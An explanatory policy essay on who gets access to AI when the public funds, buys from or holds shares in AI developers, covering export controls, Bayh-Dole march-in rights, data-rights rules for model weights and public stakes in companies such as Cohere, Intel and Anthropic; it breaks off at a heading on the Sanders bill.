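# Who gets access to powerful AI when the public funds or owns it

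## What can the public pay for or own, and what is there to have access to?

Governments give artificial intelligence (AI) developers money and computing time, buy AI services for their own departments, take shares in AI companies and sometimes train their own models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from very large amounts of data. Public access to AI concerns who else may use these systems, on what terms, and who receives what they produce. A handful of private companies make nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

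Owning part of an AI company does not guarantee access to its products. Singaporeans, through their state, own a little of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. GIC, the country's sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026 with the investment firm Coatue, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). It helped lead another round in May, which Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, also joined (GIC, 2026). On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Singaporeans lost Fable 5 three days after its release. Most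 had probably never had access to Mythos 5, which went mostly to vetted organisations, as the German broadcaster DW reported. The restriction was temporary, but it made no exception for citizens of countries whose funds had invested in Anthropic.

South Koreans will soon be in the opposite position, with free access to AI that gives them no share in the companies running it. On 15 December 2026, three teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will launch chatbots and AI agents that everyone in the country may use, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The science minister rates the service almost 90 per cent as good as some foreign companies' paid products, according to CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*.

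### Forms of public involvement

Public involvement ranges from light to heavy, depending on how much of the system the state ends up holding. A grant is at the light end, and can be money or free compute (time on the specialised computers used to train and run models). The recipient of a grant keeps whatever it makes unless the terms require otherwise. In 2024, Canada announced that it would give the Toronto company Cohere up to C$240 million for computing capacity, according to Global News in *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*.

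The form of public support seems to matter as well as the amount. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding relates to the AI that scientists use, found that public funding was associated with more use of open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone may download under a stated licence. Credits were associated with less use of these models, and direct allocations of computing infrastructure with more. These associations don't show that the form of support caused the difference, because a laboratory that applies for credits may already have wanted a commercial model.

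A purchase contract makes the state a customer, but does not necessarily give it the final say over how the product can be used. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts how the Pentagon, which was using Anthropic's models, fell out with the company in early 2026 over its refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

A government that buys shares in an AI company becomes a part-owner. On 29 October 2026 Canada committed up to C$1.6 billion for shares in Cohere. The conditions in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) include at least 1,000 technical jobs by 2030, C$1.7 billion of new computing infrastructure in Canada and a Canadian headquarters. None of them gives Canadians the right to use anything Cohere makes. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI,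 has reportedly suggested a larger scheme, with a five per cent public stake in each of the leading American AI companies (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

Some public bodies build their own models instead of relying on a company. Swedish developers trained GPT-SW3, largely on publicly funded computers, because ChatGPT handled Swedish and neighbouring languages badly. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-SW3 with several other European efforts. Switzerland's Apertus is another example.

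Full state ownership is the most extensive form of public involvement, but it is hard to find among leading AI developers. The Cairo Review's example concerns compute in China, where the government is pushing large state-owned enterprises to invest more in it while the best-known laboratories remain private or nearly so.

A single company can have several of these relationships. Cohere had public money for compute in 2024, an agreement with the Canadian government in 2025 to find uses for AI in public services, and a state shareholder in 2026.

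### Control without money

A government can also decide who uses a model without having paid for any of it. The US government did not own any of Anthropic, but its June 2026 order, an export control directive, took effect the day the company received it. The order shut out citizens of a country whose fund was one of Anthropic's lead investors.

Secrecy also affects what the public has access to. Anthropic reported that the letter gave no specifics of the security concern behind it. According to The Cairo Review, an executive order from the same month set up a voluntary process in which developers give the federal government access to new models for 30 days before release, with classified testing. The essay treats outright seizure of a company as "only the outer edge of a broader continuum", and the Fable 5 episode supports that reading, because the authority to issue the order mattered more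 than shares in deciding who could use the model.

### Six things a person can have

"Access to AI" can mean at least six different things, and a policy that delivers one may do nothing for the others.

The most durable form of access is to the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, alter it and keep using it, whatever the developer later decides. According to Cohere's documentation, the company released its Command A+ model in May 2026 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. Canada announced its investment in Cohere five months later. Canadians can download the model on the same terms as Brazilians, regardless of Canada's shares in the company.

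Most people have hosted access, in which the model stays on the provider's computers and the user reaches it through an app or a programming interface. The provider can limit this access, charge for it or switch it off. Tan and colleagues cite the example of Alibaba, which withdrew the free version of its coding tool Qwen Code in April 2026.

A person may also have access to compute, which researchers need to train a model or run a large open one. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how EuroHPC, Europe's public supercomputing body, offers time on its machines through centres called AI Factories.

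People can receive a model's outputs, such as a drug design, a proof or a piece of advice, without using the model themselves. Money can reach them too, as dividends, public spending from tax revenue, or direct payments. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, suggested in December that users of the new service might receive a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use AI, CNA reported. They would get this payment on top of free use of the service.

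The last kind of access is a say in decisions about what gets built, who may use it and at what price. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that the Cohere investment gives Canadians "a seat at the table" (*Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*). The government holds that seat, and citizens can influence the government through elections or whatever consultation it chooses to hold.

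### Two ways of sorting them

Two classifications from the research literature cover much of the same ground. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, wrote because AI companies were all promising to "democratise" the technology and meaning different things by it. They separate four meanings:

- democratising use, so that more people can use AI systems. This is mostly hosted access, plus weights for those with the machines to run them;
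- democratising development, so that more people can help to design and build them, which takes weights, compute and skills;
- democratising profits, which is access to money;
- democratising governance, which is a say in decisions.

This scheme has no separate category for outputs, but they are part of an important argument about use. Few people would gain directly from an AI tool for discovering drugs, since most of its users would be pharmaceutical researchers, and a malicious user could use it to find toxins. Seger and colleagues propose letting designated users run such a system under controls and making the resulting medicines available to anyone who needs them.

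They also argue that governance takes priority over wider use, development and profit-sharing, which are good only if the people affected want them. Sometimes a public will prefer restriction, as it does with certain medicines. The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on who counts as affected. The June order affected Fable 5's foreign users, who had no vote in the country that issued it. For decisions that cross borders, Seger and colleagues suggest assemblies of people drawn by lot, from the whole world if necessary, but no such assembly had any part in the June order.

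The second classification concerns sharing between countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. It distinguishes three things to share. Resources are the inputs to AI development: compute, data, trained people and knowledge of how to train models. Access to systems covers apps, programming interfaces and open models, so it includes both hosted use and weights. Financial proceeds are a portion of company profits or tax revenue.

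Grouping access to a model's weights with use of a hosted model hides a difference that mattered in June, when a government order switched off Fable 5 everywhere within hours. A copy of Command A+ on someone's own server would have kept running. The three kinds of access don't include a say in decisions, though Dennis and colleagues separately ask for poorer countries to have a place in AI governance.

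Clare, Manning and Dennis describe the drawbacks of each option in their summary of the same report. Sharing resources helps countries build their own AI but may spread dangerous capabilities. Sharing access is easier to arrange but needs safeguards against misuse. Sharing money gives recipients the most choice, but companies and states may resist paying, and a country that receives only money still depends on other people's technology.

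### Public AI

Public AI is the common name for AI models, data or compute that public bodies provide, own or govern for general benefit, but definitions vary. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines it fairly narrowly, as models open to the public that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. Its hypothetical examples are a public chatbot competing with private ones, a national AI agency modelled on a health service, and something like a library that offers several models and help using them. *Policy 101: Public AI* (Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir) also includes utility-style regulation of private firms. Tan and colleagues ask for public funding that goes beyond the first training run, access for everyone, hosting by publicly accountable institutions, and commitments from private companies.

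Canada's stake in Cohere is not public AI under the strict definition, because the public neither runs the models nor gains any right to use them. The Korean service comes closer because it has public funding and open access, but private companies operate it.

Vincent and colleagues themselves say the main risk is that people will ignore a public model unless it is good, or at least competitive. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, illustrates this risk. It has received more than 10 million processor-hours on public supercomputers, yet Tan and colleagues, who favour such projects and include people who work on them, call its models unremarkable beside the leading open ones.

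### Why somebody has to ration

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Published weights qualify because another copy costs almost nothing and the files can't be recalled once they are out. In 2023, Meta limited the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week, as Seger and colleagues recount.

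Getting an answer from a model's weights requires running the model, which engineers call inference. Each request uses expensive processors and electricity, and a processor handling one request has less time for others. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) likens inference to electricity for this reason. Tan and colleagues call weights on their own "inert" and describe frontier models as "impure public goods", which are free in principle but useless without something private and costly. They compare them to a library whose books are free to all, but which has grown so large that nobody can find anything without hiring a guide.

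The South Korean government is supplying the three teams with computing power equal to 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors and promises unlimited use, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026). Running day and night, 512 processors provide about 44 million processor-seconds a day, or a little under one second for each of South Korea's roughly 52 million people. The service could still meet demand, because a processor can serve many people at once, most residents will not use the service on a given day, and the government plans to supply more processors. But if demand reaches capacity, a service without prices or quotas can only make people wait, slow down, or answer with a smaller model.

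The market is already widening access to AI, which weakens the case for subsidising everyday use. Clare and colleagues point out that the price of using advanced models through programming interfaces is falling fast and that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models. Small models run on an ordinary computer. But Tan and colleagues argue that commercial access lasts only as long as it suits the company, and the Qwen Code withdrawal supports this. And even if each answer takes less computing, so that a fixed stock of machines can serve more requests, someone still has to decide who goes first when the machines are full.

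The other reason to ration access is danger, which would remain even if compute were free, as in the drug-discovery example. In either case, somebody has to decide who gets access. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends tiered access to public compute, in which some groups or uses get priority, with published criteria for who qualifies and an independent review.

The table shows the forms of public involvement against the six kinds of access. "Automatic" means the access comes with the role, and the cell lists who receives it. "Extra rule" means access requires a further decision, such as a licence, a grant condition or a law. None of the automatic access goes to individual citizens.

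| Public role | Weights | Hosted use | Compute | Outputs | Money | A say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant or free compute | Extra rule | Extra rule | Automatic: recipient | Extra rule | Extra rule | Extra rule |
| Purchase contract | Extra rule | Automatic: buying agency | Extra rule | Automatic: buying agency | Extra rule | Extra rule |
| Equity stake | Extra rule | Extra rule | Extra rule | Extra rule | Automatic: state, as a claim on the company's value | Automatic: state, if the shares carry votes |
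| Publicly built model | Automatic: public builder | Extra rule | Extra rule | Extra rule | Extra rule | Automatic: public builder |
| Full state ownership | Automatic: state | Automatic: state | Automatic: state | Automatic: state | Automatic: state | Automatic: state |
| Release rules, no money | Extra rule | Extra rule | Extra rule | Extra rule | Extra rule | Automatic: regulator |

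## Does paying for research give the public a right to the results?

Paying for research does not automatically give taxpayers a right to the results. In the United States, the main rules come from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities and companies own inventions they make with federal funds and reserves a few rights for the government. The Act deals with patents, and separate federal rules cover data and software. A model trained with public money could fall under any of these rules.

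### What the owner gets and what the government keeps

If a university chemist with a federal grant discovers a useful compound, the university must report it to the agency that funded the work, and then has two years to decide whether to keep ownership. If it does, it must apply for a patent and disclose the federal support in the application. The government may take ownership if the university fails to report the invention, declines ownership or misses the filing deadline. *Disposition of rights*, the section of the U.S. Code that sets these terms, also requires the university to share royalties with the inventor and to spend what is left, after expenses, on research or education. The university can give one company an exclusive licence, which drug companies usually want.

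The Act applies to any invention that someone "conceived or first actually reduced to practice" with federal money, as National Law Review's *Government-Funded Inventions and iEdison* explains. So an idea from before the grant is covered if the grant paid for the first working version. The same article advises companies with other funds to develop their most important inventions privately before they take government money.

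Congress wrote the Bayh-Dole Act for nonprofits and small firms. Presidents since the 1980s have told agencies to offer larger companies similar terms, though the Department of Energy and NASA have their own, stricter rules.

The government gets a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the invention anywhere in the world. This government-use licence also covers contractors working for the government, so the Army could hire a manufacturer to make the chemist's compound for soldiers. It does not help a civilian patient who cannot afford the drug.

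Patients' groups have pinned their hopes on march-in rights instead. An agency can order the owner to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. It needs one of four grounds:

- the owner is not taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use;
- the owner and its licensees are not meeting a health or safety need;
- they are not meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations;
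- an exclusive licensee has broken its promise to manufacture in the United States, or the owner never obtained that promise.

The owner can challenge the order in court. If the agency acted because of slow development or unmet public-use rules, the order has no effect until the appeals are over. An order based on health or safety can take effect during the appeals.

### Why no agency has marched in

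Agencies have received about a dozen requests to use march-in rights and have refused every one, according to GAO's *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. Most of the requests concerned the price of drugs or other medical technology.

The best-known case is Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that costs up to $178,000 a year without insurance. Researchers at the University of California invented it with federal grants, and the Japanese company Astellas sells it. Patients petitioned the government in 2021 to let other manufacturers make it. The Act's definition of "practical application" requires an invention's benefits to be available to the public "on reasonable terms", and the patients argued that this includes a reasonable price.

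The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest US funder of medical research, refused the petition for two reasons (NIH, 2023). Xtandi was already widely available, and the manufacturer estimated that more than 200,000 patients had been treated with it between 2012 and 2021. NIH also did not think using the march-in power would be an effective way to lower the price, because the process would be long and the patents had limited time left.

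NIH was partly responsible for the delay. It had rejected three petitions over seven years, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *How Soon Could President Biden Enable Generic Competition to Xtandi* (2023). But the argument about availability matters more for future cases. If a drug meets the test simply by being on pharmacy shelves, a high price can never justify marching in on that ground.

In December 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, published a draft of a non-binding framework that would have let agencies consider price. The draft did not define an unreasonable price, and none of its three worked examples about drugs relied on price. About 91 per cent of the 51,762 public comments that took a side supported the framework, while all 52 comments from universities opposed it. NIST officials told GAO that agencies had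 not reached enough agreement and that the new administration's priorities had to be considered. As of December 2025, they had no timetable for finishing the framework.

NIH went further with inventions from its own laboratories. In January 2025 it published a policy, due to start that June, requiring companies that license those inventions to submit plans for giving patients access to the resulting products. The policy does not cover inventions that universities make with NIH grants, such as Xtandi.

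The Trump administration has used the threat of march-in for other purposes. In August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard alleging that it had reported inventions late and failed to put them to use. He threatened to take over patents or license them to others. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang 2025) describes the letter as part of a wider campaign against the university. In February 2026, GAO reported that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights.

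Patent owners have so far faced more risk from neglecting their reporting duties than from charging high prices. In at least one public case, a contractor that neglected those duties signed a patent over to the government, according to National Law Review's *Remediation of Bayh-Dole Reporting Omissions*. Some people GAO interviewed still valued march-in as leverage, because the threat of an order may be enough to make an owner act.

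### Public science is in nearly every drug, but public rights are not

Even an agency willing to use march-in rights to lower prices could do so for only a few drugs. Cleary and colleagues, in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* (2023), linked NIH-funded research to 354 of the 356 drugs approved in the United States from 2010 to 2019. They counted published research on each drug or on its biological target, the part of the body's chemistry it acts on, and most of the money went to work on targets. This is a generous way to count contributions, but it reflects how much the industry relies on science it did not pay for.

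GAO describes an academic study of 883 drugs approved from 1985 to 2022, in which 68 had at least one patent disclosing federal support and only 18 had no other kind of patent. If a drug also has privately funded patents, using march-in rights to license the federally supported ones will not let a competitor sell it.

The difference arises because Bayh-Dole attaches rights to particular inventions. The government has no claim to products that follow from publicly funded discoveries anyone can read and build on. Companies have likewise built commercial AI models partly on decades of published university research. A rule about federally funded inventions would not cover a frontier model merely because its developers learned from that research.

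### Taking a share of the income

Lutnick has proposed a financial return instead. In an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick says U.S. should take a chunk of universities' patent revenue* (2025), he argued that taxpayers should get half the benefit when they fund research that leads to a patent, just as a business investor who put up all the money would get half the profits. Chan and Tierney (2026), in *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal*, note that he wanted a share of the income and had not suggested part-ownership of the patents.

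The government's half of university patent income would be much smaller than Lutnick suggested when he said it could pay for Social Security, the US public pension system. *Taxing University Royalties Would Deliver Few Benefits but Great Harms* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that opposes the idea, puts American universities' patent income at about $2.7 billion in 2024. Half of that is $1.35 billion. Social Security pays out roughly $1.5 trillion a year, so the government's share would cover about eight hours of benefits. It would also be only about two per cent of the $64.7 billion that, by Chan and Tierney's figures, the federal government spent on academic research that year.

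The law already requires a limited form of profit-sharing from nonprofits that run federally owned laboratories under contract. If a laboratory's net royalties exceed five per cent of its annual budget, the operator must pay 15 per cent of the excess to the Treasury. Until 2011 the rate was 75 per cent. Other nonprofits must spend their net royalties on research or education, so a general levy for the Treasury would probably need a change in the law.

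In a broad call for research proposals on 24 September 2025, NIST said that it might require recipients to pay royalties or share revenue in other ways, according to Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2025). A company that sells subscriptions to an AI model may earn nothing from patents, so the government would need a share of revenue, not just of royalties, to receive any of that income.

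According to UC Irvine's *COGR News Digest*, Lutnick had abandoned a different idea, involving patents and their value, by February 2026, saying it "is not going anywhere". In *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, Allen (2026) attacked suggestions that the government should manage its research spending like a venture fund. He heads the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which exists to defend the Act.

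### The case for private ownership

The main defence of Bayh-Dole is that companies need exclusive rights to justify developing publicly funded inventions. A promising compound needs years of testing before anyone can sell it, and most candidates fail. Without exclusive rights, competitors could copy the successful ones, so, the argument goes, no company would pay for the testing and the invention would stay in the laboratory. In 29 of their 52 comments on NIST's draft, universities warned that price-based march-in could bring back this problem, because companies might fear its use on technologies they had invested in.

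Before 1980, when the government owned the inventions it funded, agencies held about 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than five per cent of them, according to *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds* (Palmer, 2026). Supporters of private ownership often cite this record, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out in *Public Research and Private Development* (1996) that many of these patents came from defence contractors who could have kept ownership and had chosen not to. The companies best placed to use these inventions largely did not want them.

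The Bayh-Dole Coalition estimates that commercialising federally supported research from universities and nonprofits added $3.3 trillion to US economic output between 1996 and 2025. The estimate relies on self-reported data and does not address the disputed question of how much of this activity would have happened if universities had offered non-exclusive licences or published their discoveries without patenting them. Heather Wilson, president of the University of Texas at El Paso, also criticised the system, telling a House committee in 2025 that universities do "a lousy job" of moving inventions into companies and that Bayh-Dole may make this harder.

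### What happened with the human genome

The race to sequence the human genome in the 1990s is a better test, because one group had to publish its results and another sold access to its own.

In February 1996, scientists and funders of the publicly funded Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed on the Bermuda Principles, under which large sequencing centres should automatically release new stretches of DNA sequence longer than 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours. Funders, including NIH and Britain's Wellcome Trust, made rapid release a condition of their grants. The Bayh-Dole Act would normally have let American grantees seek patents, but it allows an agency to restrict ownership in "exceptional circumstances". NIH's genome institute warned that it might use this exception if grantees tried to patent raw sequence in bulk. The condition worked partly because it was simple enough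 that scientists knew what to release, where and when, and nobody had to decide case by case whether the public deserved access.

Celera, a private company, began sequencing the same genome in 1999. It charged companies for its data and restricted what academics could do with the free version. Celera controlled the data by contract, and its control over a gene's sequence ended when the public project sequenced that gene too. The public project had sequenced all of the genes by 2003.

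The economist Heidi Williams used this overlap in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). She compared genes that only Celera had sequenced at first with genes that were public from the start, counting later publications that linked each gene to a disease or trait and diagnostic tests based on it. The public project might have sequenced the most interesting genes first, which would make Celera's genes look neglected for reasons unrelated to access. To address this, Williams compared genes sequenced in the same year, followed individual genes as they moved from Celera's control into the public domain, and checked whether genes that Celera held for longer fared worse. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent. Genes that Celera had controlled for only a year or two still lagged years afterwards.

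Patents on genes do not seem to have had the same effect. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), by Bhaven Sampat and Williams, compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found no important difference in later research. One likely reason is that a patent application has to disclose the invention, so other scientists can study it, whereas Celera controlled access to the information itself.

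Hosted access to an AI model resembles Celera's database more than a gene patent, because researchers cannot examine the weights. Williams's result is therefore a reason to expect that closing a publicly funded model would prevent some research. The loss could be quite different from the one Williams found, because a hosted model still answers almost any question a customer asks, and researchers can often use another model instead.

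The case for exclusivity is also weaker for a finished model than for an untested drug. If the public has paid for training, it has covered much of the expense that a patent is meant to encourage a company to risk. Companies still have to pay to host and adapt the model, but they already do so with open-weight models that their competitors can also use. But releasing a model openly does not guarantee that people will use it. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that 1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, account for 99 per cent of downloads.

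### Are a model's weights an invention, data, software or a secret?

These rules were not written with AI models in mind. A model's weights fit several legal categories badly, and the choice of category affects who can get them.

Bayh-Dole covers inventions that are or may be patentable. A new training method might qualify, but a particular set of weights probably does not. The government could therefore have a right to use the method but no right to the model it produced.

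The federal grant rules in eCFR's *Intangible property* give the recipient ownership of what it creates and let the government obtain, use and publish data produced with the grant. If the recipient copyrights a work, the agency can require it to put the work in a public repository. That power might not cover a grant-funded model, because it is unclear whether model weights qualify for copyright. US law requires a human author, and training sets the weights automatically. Weights look more like data, so the government's power to publish data may be enough to open the model. In May 2026 the White House budget office and 41 other agencies proposed a broad rewrite of the grant rules, described in Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026).

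Contracts, under which the government buys work for its own purposes, use different language. The standard civilian clause, *Rights in Data-General* (2014), defines data as recorded information in any form, which plainly includes model weights. It gives the government "unlimited rights" in data first produced under the contract, so an agency can use the data for any purpose, publish it and let others use it.

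The clause grants less if the contractor copyrights the material, which usually requires the agency's written permission. The government then receives a broad licence, but for software the licence does not let it distribute copies to the public. The clause defines software as instructions that make a computer perform an operation, or the information needed to create such a program, and excludes databases. Lawyers could argue that model weights are software, because the model cannot run without them, or that they are a database, because they are stored numbers that a separate program processes. If weights count as software, the agency can use the copyrighted weights but cannot publish them.

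Weights can also be trade secrets, which is how companies usually protect their best models. A contractor can withhold confidential software or data that it developed at its own expense and give the agency a description instead. It cannot do this with data first produced under the contract. If a company adapts its own private model on a government contract, the adaptation may count as data first produced under the contract, or it may count as a "minor modification" of private software and stay under the company's control.

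A right to data does not by itself require anyone to hand it over. *Rights in Data and Copyrights*, the federal guidance on data-rights clauses, explains that the clauses set out what each side may do with the data, and that the contract must separately list what the contractor will deliver. A companion clause in many research contracts lets the agency order more of the data for up to three years after the work ends.

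Defence contracts have a middle category for software that the government and the contractor paid for together. The government gets "government-purpose rights", which let it use the software and share it with other contractors for government work, but only the contractor that developed the software may use it commercially. After a negotiable period, usually five years, the government's rights become unlimited.

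### One model under each rule

Suppose NIH pays Larkfield, an imaginary small company, $40 million to train a model that reads medical scans. Larkfield invents and patents a new training method during the work. It keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to hospitals. A rural hospital that cannot afford the subscription wants to run the model itself. The table shows what would happen under each rule, and changes the source of funds where a rule requires it.

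| Rule | What the government can do | Who may use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bayh-Dole government-use licence | Use the patented training method, or hire someone to use it | Larkfield's customers |
| March-in rights | Make Larkfield license the method to others, if one of the four grounds applies | Larkfield's customers; a competitor could train its own model with the method |
| Federal grant rules | Obtain and publish the weights, if they count as data | Everyone if NIH publishes them; otherwise Larkfield's customers |
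| Civilian contract, no copyright claim | Use and publish the weights, once it has a copy | Everyone if NIH publishes them; otherwise Larkfield's customers, NIH and anyone NIH allows |
| Civilian contract, Larkfield holds copyright and weights count as software | Use the weights and let contractors use them on its behalf | Larkfield's customers, the government and its contractors |
| Defence contract with shared costs | Use and share the weights for government purposes, usually for five years, then for any purpose | Larkfield's customers, the government and its contractors; others later if the government agrees |
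| Civilian contract to buy use of a model Larkfield built privately | Use a restricted copy, if the contract requires one | Larkfield's customers and the agency |

The hospital has no right of its own under any of these rules, so it can run the model only if an official decides to publish the weights. A freedom of information request would probably also fail. The grant rules require recipients to supply research data in response to such requests only if the data support published findings that the government used to make a binding rule. The rules also exclude trade secrets.

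Free computing time may leave the public with even less. The terms for using the machine determine what Larkfield owes in return, and if they don't cover the model's weights, a government that supplied every processor-hour might have no claim to the model. More than 1,000 contributors built BLOOM, an open language model, with subsidised time on a French public supercomputer. Linåker and colleagues describe the project as "values-driven", with public benefit among its aims, but a company that receives the same help may have other aims.

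### What a "public money, public model" clause would need

Campaigners in Europe have long argued for "public money, public code", meaning that publicly funded software should be free for the public to use. A similar requirement for AI would have to settle in advance the questions that existing rules leave open.

It would have to name the weights, to avoid disputes over whether they are software. It would also need to cover the code for running the model and any patents that a user would otherwise infringe. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, requires open-source AI to come with its weights, its code and either the training data or a sufficiently detailed description of it. A government might require less if the training data included medical records.

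The clause would need a deadline and a place to deposit the files. The 24-hour deadline in the Bermuda Principles would be too short for a model that needs safety testing, but a fixed period after training ends would work the same way. Publishing weights is irreversible, so there should be an exception for dangerous models. Someone other than the developer would have to decide when the exception applies, since a company could otherwise call its model dangerous to keep it from competitors.

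Models with both public and private funding are harder to write rules for. If NIH pays a tenth of the cost of training, requiring the company to publish everything would probably drive companies away, but exempting all models with mixed funding would let companies avoid the clause by adding a little private money. One solution is to require publication only when public funding passes a threshold, such as half the cost. Another is to follow the defence rules and give the company a few years of exclusive commercial use before the weights become public. The clause would also have to specify whether it covers later versions. Otherwise, a company could publish the original model and put its improvements into a private successor.

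The history of march-in rights suggests making publication automatic. Officials have refused every march-in request, and granting one would have required them to make a contested judgement and defend it in court. But under Bayh-Dole a university can lose an invention it fails to report, and lawyers tell their clients to take the reporting notices seriously. A clause could likewise let the government take over a model's weights if the developer misses the publication deadline.

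Companies could still refuse public money. The Bermuda Principles bound scientists who depended on public grants, but Celera had private investors and could ignore them. The richest AI developers are in the same position. A strict clause would have the most influence over universities and smaller companies, which need public support and seldom build frontier models.

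## What do citizens get when the government holds shares in an AI company?

When a government holds shares in an AI company, its citizens gain an indirect claim on the company's value but no right to use its products, as Singaporeans found with Anthropic. A share entitles its owner to part of any profits the company pays out and to the proceeds from selling it. Many shares also carry votes, mainly on who sits on the board.

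Citizens have an indirect claim because the government holds the shares and decides what to do with any income. It might spend the money on public services, send everyone a cheque, or do neither.

### The American stake in Intel

The US government's best-known holding is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to take 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at $20.47 each. Intel announced that the government would pay with $8.9 billion it had already awarded to the company. The government has no seat on Intel's board and no right to inside information, and it must vote as the board recommends, with limited exceptions. One exception covers votes that could jeopardise Intel's relationship with Washington, according to *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

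The deal also released Intel from some obligations. The government gave up its rights to share in profits and, in some circumstances, to take money back under an earlier $2.2 billion grant. It also dropped the construction and production milestones that Intel would have had to reach before receiving much of the new money. The public therefore gave up specific claims on how Intel used its grants in exchange for a stake in the company as a whole.

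The 433.3 million Intel shares in the US government's deal were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, according to Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*. Both figures include shares that the government does not have yet. Intel issued about 275 million shares when the deal closed, and it releases the rest as it receives payments under Secure Enclave, a programme that supports chipmaking for the US government. Kasanmascheff reports that Intel had released about 24 million of the remaining shares by late September, so the government held roughly 299 million, worth under $17 billion at the November price.

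The U.S. government's shares in Intel don't entitle Americans to Intel chips or discounts on them. Even the government's own supply of secure chips depends on the Secure Enclave program, not on the shares.

### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI has proposed giving shares away, an idea that its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly first raised with President Trump in 2025 (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). In April 2026 the company published a proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, giving every citizen a stake in the growth the technology produces. Altman has suggested putting five per cent stakes in the leading American developers into a fund modelled on Alaska's oil-wealth fund. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reported that none of the other companies had said whether they would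 join, and that creating the fund would probably take an act of Congress.

Trump has sounded interested in public stakes in AI companies but has not committed to them. In June he told reporters that "pieces" of the companies could go to the American public, which would become a partner in them. Asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview TIME published on 1 October, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). His administration already holds stakes in other companies, from small mining firms to Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026), which also mentions a report that Trump has raised the idea of investing in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

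### Two different bargains

Canada's investment in Cohere shows that a government can negotiate for benefits beyond those that come with shares. In return for up to C$1.6 billion, or about C$38 per Canadian, the government obtained promises about jobs, computing infrastructure and the location of Cohere's headquarters. It could also have asked for cheap access for schools, or a year's notice before Cohere withdraws a model. The conditions it announced protect Canada's AI industry and benefit Canadians more as workers than as users.

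Anthropic has promised shares for public purposes without giving any to a government. In October 2026 it announced a Public Benefit Fund, starting with five per cent of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another two per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a set baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value would include five such rises, and the fund could hold 15 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large charitable donations or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted.

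The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the public has no vote in it and no legal claim on it. Its advantage over a government stake is that no regulator profits from the shares. The fund does not include Anthropic's discounts on Claude for nonprofits and scientific institutions, because the company treats them as part of its ordinary business. Anthropic's plan therefore separates money from access as clearly as a government stake does.

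### The Sanders bill

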